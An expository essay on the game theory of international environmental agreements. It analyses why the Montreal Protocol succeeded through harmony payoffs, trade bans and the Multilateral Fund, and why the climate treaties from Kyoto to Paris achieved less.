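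The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery, because weather affects how much ozone the Antarctic loses each spring. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, as ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported. Researchers blamed an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps cold air over the pole. One of them, Paul Newman, said the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals in the air were still at their 2000 peak. Manufacturers may still legally turn some of these chemicals into plastics and other products, and according to MIT, leaks from this use could delay recovery by years.

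The treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that it cut greenhouse gas emissions four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that an effective treaty has to attract broad participation, get its members to comply and require deep cuts. One or two of these are easy to achieve, since governments will join and obey a treaty that requires nothing of them. The Montreal Protocol achieved all three, but countries might have made deep cuts without it. The best evidence on that question concerns the United States.

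### What the United States stood to gain

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the United States would gain from the Protocol if all parties carried it out and if only the United States did. Barrett reproduced the estimates in a book, and Sunstein took them from that book.

| United States, billions of 1985 dollars | All parties cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
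| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

If we set the outcome with no controls anywhere at zero, then in billions of dollars P is 0, S is 1,352 and R is 3,554. The table doesn't give T, the payoff from letting everyone else cut, but if the benefits of American and foreign cuts simply add up, T is 3,575 − 1,373 = 2,202. The ranking is then R > T > S > P, so the United States does better by cutting whatever others do. Even if the benefits don't simply add up, the United States would gain from free riding only if its own cuts were worth less than $21 billion once everyone else was cutting, compared with $1,373 billion when nobody else was.

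On these figures, the United States was in a harmony game, because it would have gained from cutting production even if every other country had kept producing. So Sunstein is right that it did not face a prisoner's dilemma, and it did not face an assurance game either.

These numbers are open to question. They rest on a projection of more than 5 million skin cancer deaths by 2165, which a 50 per cent cut in CFCs would reduce to 200,000. Sunstein concedes that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. But the benefit of acting alone was about 65 times the cost, so acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overstated the value of each life many times over. The discount rate, which analysts use to convert future benefits into present values, is a bigger worry because the officials chose a fairly low one. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit a century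 away counts for less than a hundredth of its face value.

Better evidence of American preferences comes from inside the Reagan administration. The Office of Management and Budget opposed strict controls and the EPA supported them. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then did its own study, which found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls, whether one used industry's estimate of that cost or the EPA's. A senior participant called the study a major break in the argument. The study came before the final decision, so we don't have to infer American preferences from what the United States did later.

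American behaviour still fits these figures. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans without a promise from any other country, and production for that use fell by nearly 95 per cent. From 1983 it asked other countries to adopt the same ban, which would have cost the United States almost nothing.

Still, a nation's total costs and benefits don't always predict what its government will do. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commentary on Sunstein's approach, makes this objection, and European policy in the 1980s supports it. Europeans were also at risk of skin cancer, so a calculation like the EPA's should have favoured deep cuts there too. Yet the European Community resisted American-style controls for a decade and entered the final negotiations wanting only a freeze. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government paid close attention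 to the country's main producer. European officials also thought the science was speculative. European governments either expected much smaller benefits than the Americans did or gave more weight to the people who would bear the costs.

The United States would have gained a great deal by cutting ozone-depleting chemicals alone, but it wanted a treaty so that other countries would cut them too. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7 per cent by 2050 without controls. It projected that American cuts alone would reduce the loss to 10.4 per cent, and that the treaty would reduce it to 1.9 per cent. Sunstein adds that joining sent a useful signal to voters and other governments, and that the negotiations spread information about the danger and the cost of avoiding it.

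### Whether other governments would have cut anyway

*The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994; journal version 1997) is the most direct challenge to the treaty's reputation. It starts from the theory of voluntary contributions to a public good, in which a government cuts emissions until the next unit costs more than it is worth to its own country, ignoring the benefit to other countries. The theory predicts that rich countries will cut more than poor ones because they can afford more of everything, including clean air. It also predicts larger cuts in countries whose people care more about the problem.

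Sandler and Murdoch tested this on reductions in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. National income and two measures of taste, meaning how much people value a thing, accounted for most of the variation in how far countries cut emissions. A second test, using rankings of countries, suggested that the same variables also explained early participation in the treaty. They concluded that the cuts were entirely consistent with non-cooperative behaviour and that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". Sunstein, drawing on the 1997 version, says many countries cut emissions before the treaty took effect and by more than it required.

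When Sandler and Murdoch applied the same test to the Helsinki Protocol, which limits sulphur emissions in Europe, they found that countries behaved differently than under the Montreal Protocol. They attributed the difference to geography. Sulphur harms some places more than others, so a country has particular reasons to care about its own emissions and its neighbours', whereas a tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is released.

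But a link between income and cuts does not by itself show that governments were acting alone. Imagine ten identical countries in which each percentage point cut by any one of them is worth 5 to every country. The first point costs the country making the cut 1, the second costs 2, and so on. A government that counts only its own country's benefit stops at 5 per cent, while governments that count the benefits to all ten stop at 50 per cent. Suppose one country is richer, and each point is half as burdensome for it. It cuts 10 per cent on its own or 100 per cent under full cooperation, twice as much as the others in both cases. Because the rich country cuts more whether or not anyone is cooperating, we also need to know whether the total cut was larger than self-interest would have produced.

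The timing makes this harder to judge, because governments that cut in 1988 knew a treaty was coming, and Sunstein notes that they might have done less without it. The data also come from years when the target was a 50 per cent cut. A government might halve its CFC use for its own reasons, starting with spray cans that consumers hardly missed, and still need a treaty to give up the rest.

Abman and colleagues offer some later evidence that the limits often did not bind. They compared countries' consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals with their treaty targets in the three years before and after a regional trade agreement. Consumption rose relative to the targets, but most countries stayed in compliance because they had already been well below their limits. The limits were therefore probably not their only reason for holding back. Trade agreements that included a clause on these chemicals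 offset the rise, whether or not the clause was enforceable.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

Barrett's explanation concerns countries that did have a reason to free-ride. The Protocol required its members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and it provided for later bans on products containing them, such as refrigerators.

Barrett gives two reasons for an environmental treaty to restrict trade. One is to prevent leakage, where production moves to countries outside the treaty and cancels out part of the members' cuts. The other is to make staying out expensive. Both reasons applied at Montreal. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the ban on trade with non-members kept producers from moving to a non-member country and still selling to members.

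The model in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, a 2021 set of lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, begins without a ban. When one of *N* countries cuts its emissions, it gives up *Y*, and every country, itself included, gains *bY*. No country gains by cutting alone, because *b* is less than 1, but all of them gain if all cut, because *bN* is more than 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

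A voluntary treaty improves on this only slightly. Its members will cut only if there are more than 1/*b* of them, since otherwise each would lose by cutting. Once there are just enough members, no other country wants to join, and the treaty would collapse if any member left. If *N* is 100 and *b* is 0.03, the treaty stops at 34 members. Each member gains only 0.02*Y*, while each of the 66 free riders gains 1.02*Y*. All 100 countries together gain 68*Y* of a possible 200*Y*.

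Now suppose members refuse to trade with non-members, and each trading partner a country loses this way costs it *g*. Consider a country deciding whether to join when *z* others already have.

A country that joins pays for its own cut and loses trade with every country still outside, so its payoff is *bY*(*z* + 1) − *Y* − *g*(*N* − *z* − 1).

A country that stays out benefits from the members' cuts without making its own, but it loses its trade with all of them. Its payoff is *bYz* − *gz*.

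Joining is at least as good as staying out when *z* ≥ (*N* − 1)/2 + *Y*(1 − *b*)/(2*g*). The right-hand side is the tipping point of participation, above which each remaining state does better by joining. The first term is half of the other countries, because even a country that paid nothing for its cut would want to be on the side with most of its trading partners. The second term is half the net cost of the cut (what the country pays less what it gets back), measured in lost trading partners. The net cost is halved because, with each new member, a country inside the treaty keeps one more partner and a country outside loses one more, which improves the case for joining by 2*g*.

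With 100 countries and a net cost of joining equal to the loss of 20 trading partners, the tipping point is 59.5 other members. When 59 others have joined, staying out is better by *g*. When 60 have joined, joining is better by *g*, and when all 99 have joined, it is better by 79*g*. Both nobody joining and everybody joining are stable outcomes, but every country prefers the second. The ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which Barrett calls a coordination game.

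The ban therefore doesn't guarantee success. In this example, a treaty with 30 members would collapse, because its members would gain by going back to trading with the other 70. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes a coordination game as the best that linking trade to a public good can achieve, so something else has to get enough countries to join.

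The Protocol helped with this by not entering into force until at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. Governments that ratified early didn't have to make cuts or stop any trade until enough large consumers had joined. Eleven is far fewer than the 60 in the example, but real countries don't trade equally with all the others. The example's tipping point comes when members account for about 60 per cent of a country's trade in these goods. If trade roughly followed consumption, the treaty would have started just above that point. The example's numbers are invented, so we can conclude only that a few large consumers could have been enough.

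A threat to stop trading also has to be credible, since members lose trade by carrying it out. Barrett has warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility for a climate treaty. The Montreal ban was more credible because members would have wanted it even if it had persuaded nobody to join. Without it, companies in member countries would have had to give up CFCs while competitors outside kept making them and selling them in the same market. The banned goods were also a small part of world trade, so members lost little by enforcing the ban.

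It is harder to show that the ban changed any government's decision. By the OECD's count, 163 countries had ratified by 1997, which could mean that the treaty had passed its tipping point or that governments were responding separately to the same alarming science, including the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. In Barrett's model, one country's ratification makes another's more attractive, whereas in the voluntary theory, others' cuts give a country less reason to make its own, at least if each further cut does less good than the last. An analyst could in principle tell the two apart by checking whether countries joined soon after their trading partners. But countries that trade together often have similar incomes, ministers who talk to each other and newspapers that report the same science, so they might join at about the same time even without the ban.

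### Developing countries, the grace period and the Fund

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their demand was rising. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90 per cent of the chemicals. Developing countries also had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, because the skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people. In Barrett's notation, their *b* was lower than that of the United States.

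The treaty first offered developing countries more time. Article 5 let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay its cuts for ten years. It could increase its use up to a fixed level during that decade, and would then have to halve it over the next ten years.

*Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic paper on the Protocol, concluded that this grace period made the agreement unstable. A country that joins gets access to members' markets at once but does not have to make cuts for ten years. By then, it may have built new factories that use CFCs and so have more to lose from cutting. It can then demand money or leave. In the example above, though, once everyone else has joined, staying in is worthwhile as long as the net cost is below 99*g*, so that cost would have to rise almost fivefold before leaving became worthwhile.

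A large country that makes CFCs mainly for its own people has no such slack, because it has little trade to lose. If its net cost is 120*g*, its tipping point is 109.5. That is more than the number of other countries, so it would stay out even if all of them had joined. If the others pay it 40*g*, its tipping point falls to 89.5, and it will join once 90 others have.

Members began to make such payments after the London meeting of 1990. The London Amendment committed developed countries to cover developing countries' agreed incremental costs, the extra expense of switching to other chemicals and equipment, through the Multilateral Fund. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides how to spend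 the money. Each decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the Fund alone.

China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The ban on importing CFCs from non-members had applied since 1990 and had not been enough by itself to make either join. The Stimson Center says help with the cost of new technology attracted China, and India worried about depending on developed countries for that technology. The ban may still have helped, since it was due to cover more products. But the order of events suggests the Fund was the deciding factor.

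By the EPA's figures, other countries' participation was worth some $2,200 billion to the United States alone. That is more than 400 times the $5 billion that all donors paid into the Fund over three decades, even before adjusting for inflation. The United States could have paid for the whole Fund itself and still gained far more than it spent. *Who will win the ozone game* concludes that developing countries failed to exploit a strong bargaining position over these payments, and the figures support this. Those countries could have held out for much more, though any that held out too long would have faced the trade ban.

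The Fund also shaped how the treaty deals with countries that miss their targets. A committee of ten parties reviews the figures each government reports. Governments can report their own failures and ask for help, and the usual response is money or technical advice. The parties can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, which would deprive it of either trade or funding, but Abman and colleagues write that the parties had never done so by 2022. The grace period did not break the agreement, although scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC in 2018, which investigators traced to illegal production in China.

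### Which explanation fits which countries

Harmony fits the United States best, and probably also Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway, which joined it in pressing for strict controls. These governments did not need a trade ban or a promise from other countries to make their first cuts. Sandler and Murdoch's results support this for the late 1980s, when rich countries made most of the cuts.

The European Community is a mixed case. In 1987 it accepted deeper cuts than it wanted in return for others doing the same, which looks more like bargaining than harmony. But by 1990 it was asking for a firm timetable to eliminate CFCs. Its own payoffs had probably moved towards the American ones, because the science had become stronger and Britain's main producer now saw a market for substitutes. The treaty's trade rules had not changed enough to explain the shift.

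Barrett's model is most convincing for smaller countries that bought CFCs, or products containing them, from the treaty's early members. These countries had little to gain from their own cuts and could not easily replace their suppliers. Once the large producers had joined, staying out meant losing those suppliers. For China and India, trade pressure was weaker and the Fund mattered more.

The treaty would have failed if only the first group had wanted it. The EPA expected the world to lose half of the ozone layer by 2100 if nobody controlled these chemicals, 49 per cent if only the United States carried out the Protocol, and 1.2 per cent with the treaty. Self-interest explains why the United States pushed so hard, but nearly all of the expected protection depended on cuts in other countries, many of which would not have made those cuts without the trade rules or the money.

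## Climate cooperation from Kyoto to Paris

Cutting carbon dioxide is harder than phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals because it means replacing most of the world's energy supply. And no global climate treaty has restricted trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for 37 countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 drew in nearly every country by letting each one set its own target. Global emissions kept rising under both agreements.

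The usual explanation for weak climate cooperation is free riding. Some scholars think instead that governments lack trust in each other, and others think that governments are mainly in conflict with their own coal companies and voters.

### Why a voluntary treaty stays small

Without a trade ban, the many-player prisoner's dilemma from the Montreal discussion leads only to a treaty with few members. In a version with ten identical states, each state that cuts emissions loses 1, and its cut gives every state, itself included, 0.3. A state that cuts alone has a net loss of 0.7, but if all ten cut, each has a net gain of 2.

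Three treaty members would each get 0.9 at a cost of 1, so a treaty needs at least four members to be worth having. Each of the four gains 0.2 after costs, while each of the six outsiders gets 1.2 at no cost. As before, the treaty grows no further, because an outsider that joined would end up with 0.5 instead of 1.2. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett's work in the 1990s made this idea central to the study of environmental agreements.

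Suppose scientists then find that climate damage is worse than they thought, so each cut is worth 0.6 to every state. Two members are now enough to cover their own costs, and the stable treaty shrinks to two.

| | Each cut is worth 0.3 to every state | Each cut is worth 0.6 to every state |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable treaty | 4 | 2 |
| Gain to each member | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gain to each outsider | 1.2 | 1.2 |
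| Gain to each state if all ten cut | 2 | 5 |
| Share of the possible total gain achieved | 40% | 20% |

This result depends on what the remaining members do when one leaves. A state stays in the four-member treaty only because the others would stop cutting if it left. With the higher benefit, two states will cut even if no others do, so a third can leave and still gain from their cuts. All ten states could sustain a treaty if they could credibly threaten to stop cutting as soon as anyone left. But the nine remaining members would still gain 1.7 each by continuing to cut, so a state thinking of leaving would not believe the threat.

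The example also assumes that states are identical, that they choose once, that a cut is all or nothing, and that nobody can pay or punish anyone else. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) drops the all-or-nothing assumption and lets states choose how much to cut, with each further cut costing more than the last. When a member leaves, the others cut a little less instead of stopping. In a treaty with *m* members, after the cost and benefit terms cancel, staying is worth (*m* − 1)²/2 to each member and leaving is worth (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2). With three members, both are worth 2. With four, staying is worth 4.5 and leaving is worth 6. The treaty can therefore never have more than three members, however serious the damage.

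So treaties do not necessarily shrink as the stakes rise, although both versions predict very few members. Real agreements are often much larger, which economists have called the paradox of international agreements. One explanation is that many members do little more than they would have done anyway, as Sandler and Murdoch argued about early CFC cuts.

Harstad offers another answer. Climate treaties limit emissions but leave investment in clean energy to each country. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it for a deeper cut at the next negotiation. Countries that expect this invest less as the negotiation approaches. If a member left, the rest would prefer a short agreement, hoping the member would soon rejoin, and the frequent negotiations would keep investment low. This would hurt the country that left too, so members have more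 reason to stay, and the treaty can have more than three members.

### Which game two great powers might be playing

These models assume a prisoner's dilemma from the start. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, began instead with all 144 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes without ties. They kept the 25 games in which both players prefer joint cuts to joint pollution and each player's pollution harms the other.

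| Type of game | Number | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 8 | Both cut |
| Prisoner's dilemma and two close relatives | 3 | Both pollute |
| Assurance game | 1 | Both cut, or both pollute |
| Chicken and four close relatives | 5 | One cuts and the other pollutes |
| "Unhappy" games | 6 | One cuts and the other pollutes |
| Cycle | 2 | None |

A very cautious player picks the choice whose worst possible result is least bad. Two such players both cut emissions in Chicken and its relatives, but in the "unhappy" games one of them still pollutes.

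The count shows how many games are possible, but not how likely each one is. Requiring that both sides prefer joint cuts also rules out deadlock by assumption. DeCanio and Fremstad accept that a small oil exporter might want everyone else to keep polluting, but they do not think this applies to the major powers. They set aside the eight no-conflict games because twenty years of talks had achieved so little. They infer the payoffs from the outcome, but the outcome would be the same if governments had misjudged the danger or could not get laws past their own legislatures.

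They favour the assurance game because of the risk of catastrophe. In 2009 China produced 25 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from energy and the United States 18 per cent. They argue that if either country could cause a climate catastrophe alone, a government that understood this would rather cut emissions alongside its rival than keep polluting while its rival cut.

But greater danger alone does not create an assurance game, which requires a cut to be worth more to a state when others cut too. In the ten-state example, raising the benefit of a cut from 0.3 to 0.6 still leaves every state better off polluting, and raising it above 1 makes every state cut on its own, which is harmony. It never becomes an assurance game, because the value of a state's cut does not depend on what the others do. A known threshold of warming that states could avoid crossing only by acting together could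 create that dependence, though experiments suggest that players cooperate much less when they are unsure where the threshold is.

Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi, in *Coordination games vs prisoner's dilemma in sustainability games*, raise a different objection. If trust were the only obstacle, each government could announce that it would cut emissions, and the others would believe it because nobody would gain by cheating, so talks should rarely fail. This is a good argument against the simplest assurance account, but it is weaker where governments change, because one president's sincere promise is little guide to what the next will do.

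They also point out that a polluter bears only part of the damage it does. Suppose one country's pollution causes damage of 4, shared equally by all countries, and earns the polluter a profit of 1. With two countries, the polluter's share of the damage is 2, which exceeds its profit, so it would rather stay clean if the other does. With ten, its share is only 0.4, so it pollutes. An analysis that holds for the United States and China may therefore not hold for a conference of nearly 200 governments.

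Worsening damage can even make cooperation harder in their model. In a repeated game, countries keep their promises because the others would otherwise go back to polluting. Once the climate is bad enough that everyone would cut emissions anyway, nobody believes that threat, so a country can pollute now and count on the others to cut later.

### When early cuts make later ones cheaper

Thomas Hale's 2020 account of "catalytic cooperation" gives a better reason to expect an assurance game. In his view, some governments, cities and companies benefit from cutting emissions whatever others do, and their early cuts make it cheaper or more attractive for others to follow. International institutions should therefore help these first movers and make it easy for others to join later, rather than focus on punishing those that lag behind.

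The ten-state example illustrates this if the benefit stays at 0.3 but the cost of a cut falls by 0.1 for every other state that cuts. The first state to cut still pays 1 and loses 0.7. Once seven others have cut, the cost is 0.3 and a state breaks even. Once all nine others have cut, it pays 0.1 and gains 0.2. Both no cuts and universal cuts are now stable, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. If the cost falls below 0.3 even for the first state to cut, the game becomes harmony and the treaty is no longer needed to persuade anyone to cut.

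*Transforming Climate Dilemmas from Tragedy to Cooperation* (2021) systematically maps how changing the way players rank a few outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, Chicken or harmony. Whether real payoffs have changed in this way depends mostly on the price of clean technology.

### Free riding or domestic conflict

All these labels treat a country as a single player. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, think this is the basic mistake. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with senior figures, and found weak evidence that worry about free riders had shaped climate policy. They argue that policy depends mainly on which domestic groups gain and lose from it. Coal miners, oil companies and drivers pay for a carbon tax, while makers of wind turbines gain from a subsidy. A government's policy changes when one group becomes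 more powerful than the others.

*Comment*, a published reply by Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), identifies two predictions on which Aklin and Mildenberger's argument relies. If free riding were the problem, governments would respond to each other's policies, and they would do nothing until a treaty restrained free riders. Aklin and Mildenberger found neither pattern.

The standard model doesn't make either prediction. In the ten-state example, a state does best by polluting whether or not the others cut, so it has no reason to respond to them. States would respond only if they had agreed to reward and punish each other. Free riders may also make some cuts. In the earlier example of ten countries cutting CFCs, each still made a small cut for its own benefit. A modest carbon tax adopted without regard to other countries is therefore consistent with free riding.

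This makes the free-riding account hard to refute, which is also a weakness. Better evidence would come from comparing what a government does alone with what it offers to do if others join in. In 2007, as Barrett describes, the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent from the 1990 level by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by 30 per cent if the United States and other industrialised countries did the same. Taken at face value, one third of the larger cut depended on other countries. The unconditional 20 per cent cut was easier than it looked, because emissions in the 27 member countries were already almost 8 per cent below the 1990 level.

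The Europeans had made conditional offers before. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on the condition that other rich countries adopt one too. Those countries refused, and the Community dropped the tax. The condition suggests that European governments cared about free riding, though they may instead have been using it to block a tax that their own industries disliked.

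### Inferring the game from emissions

Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss tried to settle the question statistically in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, a June 2026 preprint that has not passed peer review. They modelled the world as two blocs that gradually shift towards whichever choice has been giving the higher payoff. Each bloc's emissions equal its level of defection multiplied by a fixed amount of carbon dioxide. They then looked for the payoffs that best reproduced the world's annual emissions from 1850 to 2022.

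The best prisoner's dilemma model was typically off by 0.93 billion tonnes a year, and the best assurance game model by 1.53 billion. The researchers conclude that climate change is a free-riding problem rather than a coordination failure. They add that Aklin and Mildenberger could still be right about how individual governments decide, because domestic conflict may be how the incentive to free-ride takes effect.

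The comparison is less informative than it seems. In the best-fitting version, both blocs begin in 1850 with more than 98 per cent restraint. The model therefore counts having almost no power stations and no cars as restraint, and industrialisation as a decision to abandon it, although almost nobody was thinking about the climate for most of the period. Players who start out restrained in an assurance game tend to stay that way, so that game had little chance of matching rising emissions. A fairer test would start around 1990, when governments began negotiating, and would include more than two players.

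Chicken also fit the data as well as the prisoner's dilemma when the two blocs were identical. When the blocs differed, the fitting procedure found two separate solutions for Chicken, so Banihashemi and colleagues could not compare it fairly with the other games. Their data cannot show whether a country would rather cut alone than see everyone pollute. They acknowledge that they held payoffs and carbon intensity constant for 173 years, which leaves out any technology that might have changed the game.

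### What Kyoto achieved

Before Kyoto, some governments set emissions targets without a treaty. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg adopted the target for themselves, and all four missed it. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32 per cent.

Kyoto turned promises into legal limits by requiring industrialised countries to bring their emissions for 2008 to 2012 about 5 per cent below a base year, usually 1990. Developing countries had no limits. Negotiators meant the protocol as a first step, with tighter limits and more countries to follow. The following figures from Barrett, which leave out forests and land use, show where some of the parties stood three years before the limits took effect.

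| | Kyoto limit, change from base year | Actual change by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −7% | +16.3% |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% |
| European Community (15 states) | −8% | −1.5% |
| Spain, within the European total | +15% | +53.3% |
| United Kingdom, within the European total | −12.5% | −14.8% |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% |

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The vote looks like an objection to free riders, but it also suited senators from coal and oil states, who would have opposed the treaty on any terms. Much of the evidence from this period fits both explanations.

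The American refusal weakened the treaty for everyone else. Canada and Japan feared that their industries would lose business to American competitors, so they demanded generous credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying. Granting that credit kept both countries in the treaty but reduced its effect on emissions.

The Canadian government that ratified Kyoto did not adopt the policies needed to meet the country's limit, and predicted that emissions would be 45 per cent above the limit by 2010. The next government gave up on the target, and in December 2011 Canada announced its withdrawal. The main penalty for missing a target was a stricter limit in the following period. This was almost useless as a punishment for free riding, because a country could avoid it by leaving or by refusing to accept another limit.

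All 36 countries that stayed to the end of the first period met their limits, though nine had to buy allowances or credits from abroad. Their compliance is a poor measure of how far the treaty changed their behaviour. Russian and Ukrainian emissions had collapsed with Soviet industry before anyone negotiated limits, which left both countries with allowances they did not need. A country that bought these could comply without any reduction in global emissions. The recession that began in 2008 also made the limits easier to meet.

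In 2012 the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated Kyoto's effect by comparing countries that accepted limits with countries that did not. They estimated that the treaty had reduced emissions within the committed countries by about 7 per cent, but found no reduction in those countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import. If that is right, much of the cut came from production moving to countries without limits, such as China, and the effect on the climate was small.

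Kyoto had far more members than Barrett's theory allows, but the former communist countries gave up nothing at first, and the European states acted as a bloc. The number of independent players that accepted a costly limit was closer to half a dozen, and one of them, Canada, later left. The theory is therefore better at predicting how many countries will make a real sacrifice than how many will sign.

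### Why nearly every country joined Paris

Under the Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review system, each country must set its own target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years. It faces no penalty for setting a weak target or missing a strong one. A government could therefore join by promising only what it already intended to do, which made near-universal membership easy to get.

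Harstad argues that such an arrangement may still reduce emissions more than a stricter one. A government is unsure whether others will ratify and comply, so it may promise somewhat more than it would do alone to make the agreement less likely to fall apart. In his model, each member gives every other member's interests a weight *v* when it makes its pledge, where *v* = 1 means that it counts them as much as its own. The largest stable treaty then has 1 + 2/*v* members.

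This gives the familiar three members if *v* is 1, as it might be in a well-run negotiation over binding limits, and 21 if *v* is 0.1. Each member's cut is proportional to *v*(*m* − 1), which is 2 in both cases, so each of the 21 cuts as much as each of the three did, and the total is seven times as large. The 21 members' pledges are shallow only compared with what they would cut if they gave each other's interests full weight, which is ten times as much.

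Modest pledges are also easier to keep. Suppose everyone would stop cutting emissions if one country cheated. A country would then keep a pledge with full weight only if it valued the next period at least half as much as the present one. When *v* is 0.1, it need only value the next period one twentieth as much.

The advantage disappears if there are only a few important emitters and most of them would join a strict treaty anyway. Suppose there are only ten important emitters. A weight of 2/9 brings in all ten, each cutting 2, for a total of 20. If nine were committed to a strict treaty regardless, each would cut 8, for a total of 72. Harstad suggests that the world moved away from this second situation, towards one where the advantage exists. In the 1990s rich countries produced a larger share of emissions and many were ready to accept limits. By the 2010s China and other emerging economies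 had become too important to leave out, and some of Kyoto's original members no longer wanted binding limits.

This account fits the order of events, but it comes from applying a theory to two treaties, and nobody has measured *v* for either. If governments at Paris pledged only what they already planned to do, *v* was close to zero and the agreement added almost nothing, however many countries joined.

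By Harstad's reasoning, the five-year cycle also gives countries less reason to invest in clean energy, because they expect to renegotiate soon. A longer commitment would encourage investment, but nobody knows what emissions should be in thirty years. Keeping the old target in force until countries agree on a new one would help with both problems, because a country that had invested would find the old target acceptable and so have a stronger bargaining position.

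Some economists describe the change from Kyoto to Paris as a change of game. In Quartz's *Game theory says the Paris Agreement looks like a winner*, the economist Parkash Chander says Kyoto resembled a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cut emissions while others did not would lose money. He thinks Paris builds trust through voluntary targets and repeated meetings, and Fremstad calls it an assurance game. But voluntary targets alone do not make it less profitable to pollute while others cut, so other incentives are needed. Fremstad suggests the rewards of leading the way and the damage to a free rider's reputation, and Chander adds payments to poorer countries.

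The political scientist Oleg Smirnov is less hopeful. He told Quartz that the agreement mixes features of both games and that most countries will leave the largest steps to a few. He used emissions data to examine whether the Paris goals would survive an American withdrawal. In his analysis, rich countries had already pledged about as much as they could, so China, India, Mexico and Brazil would have to make up the difference and consider that unfair.

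Barrett and Dannenberg tested pledge-and-review in a laboratory experiment published in 2016. Groups of players agreed on a collective target, then each player announced a pledge and decided how much money to contribute. In some groups, the players also reviewed one another. Review led groups to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but it had much less effect on how much they contributed. The players were students with small sums at stake, and they did not face the voters and lobbyists that governments do. Still, the result is a reason not to treat more ambitious national pledges as evidence that emissions will fall.

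### Late 2026

Global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. In its 2025 report, the agency projected that the policies then in place would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Its projection a year earlier was 3.1°C, but part of the drop came from a change in method. If governments carried out all their pledges, it projected 2.3 to 2.5°C, still above the Paris goal of staying well below 2°C.

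The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. The same month, his administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 Framework Convention, which no country had ever done. The other parties are due to meet in Antalya, Turkey, in November for COP31, the Convention's thirty-first annual conference.

American withdrawals partly test these competing descriptions of climate cooperation. In an assurance game, the departure of the second-largest emitter should make other countries doubt that the rest will cut emissions, and some should leave too. None did when the United States first left the Paris Agreement in 2020. The others may have wanted to cut emissions regardless, as Aklin and Mildenberger would expect, or membership may simply require so little that leaving isn't worth the embarrassment. Governments' energy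 policies are better evidence than their continued membership, but fuel prices and elections affect those policies too.

It is just as hard to say how much Paris has reduced emissions. The outlook has clearly improved since governments adopted it, when the Environment Programme projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming. But almost every country joined, and the few that never ratified, such as Iran and Yemen, differ from the rest in too many other ways to serve as a good comparison group. Solar panels and batteries had also been getting cheaper for years before 2015, and they would have displaced some coal and oil without any agreement.

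Technology appears to be the larger cause of progress. Clean energy has spread fastest in electricity and cars, where it became cheap, and slowly in steel, cement and aviation, where it still costs more. A treaty that made governments accept real sacrifices should have had more effect in those slower sectors. Banihashemi and colleagues also expect cheaper clean energy to weaken the temptation to free-ride, and suggest that it could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game or a harmony game. They add that penalties such as carbon border charges, which the Paris Agreement does not include, could have a similar effect.

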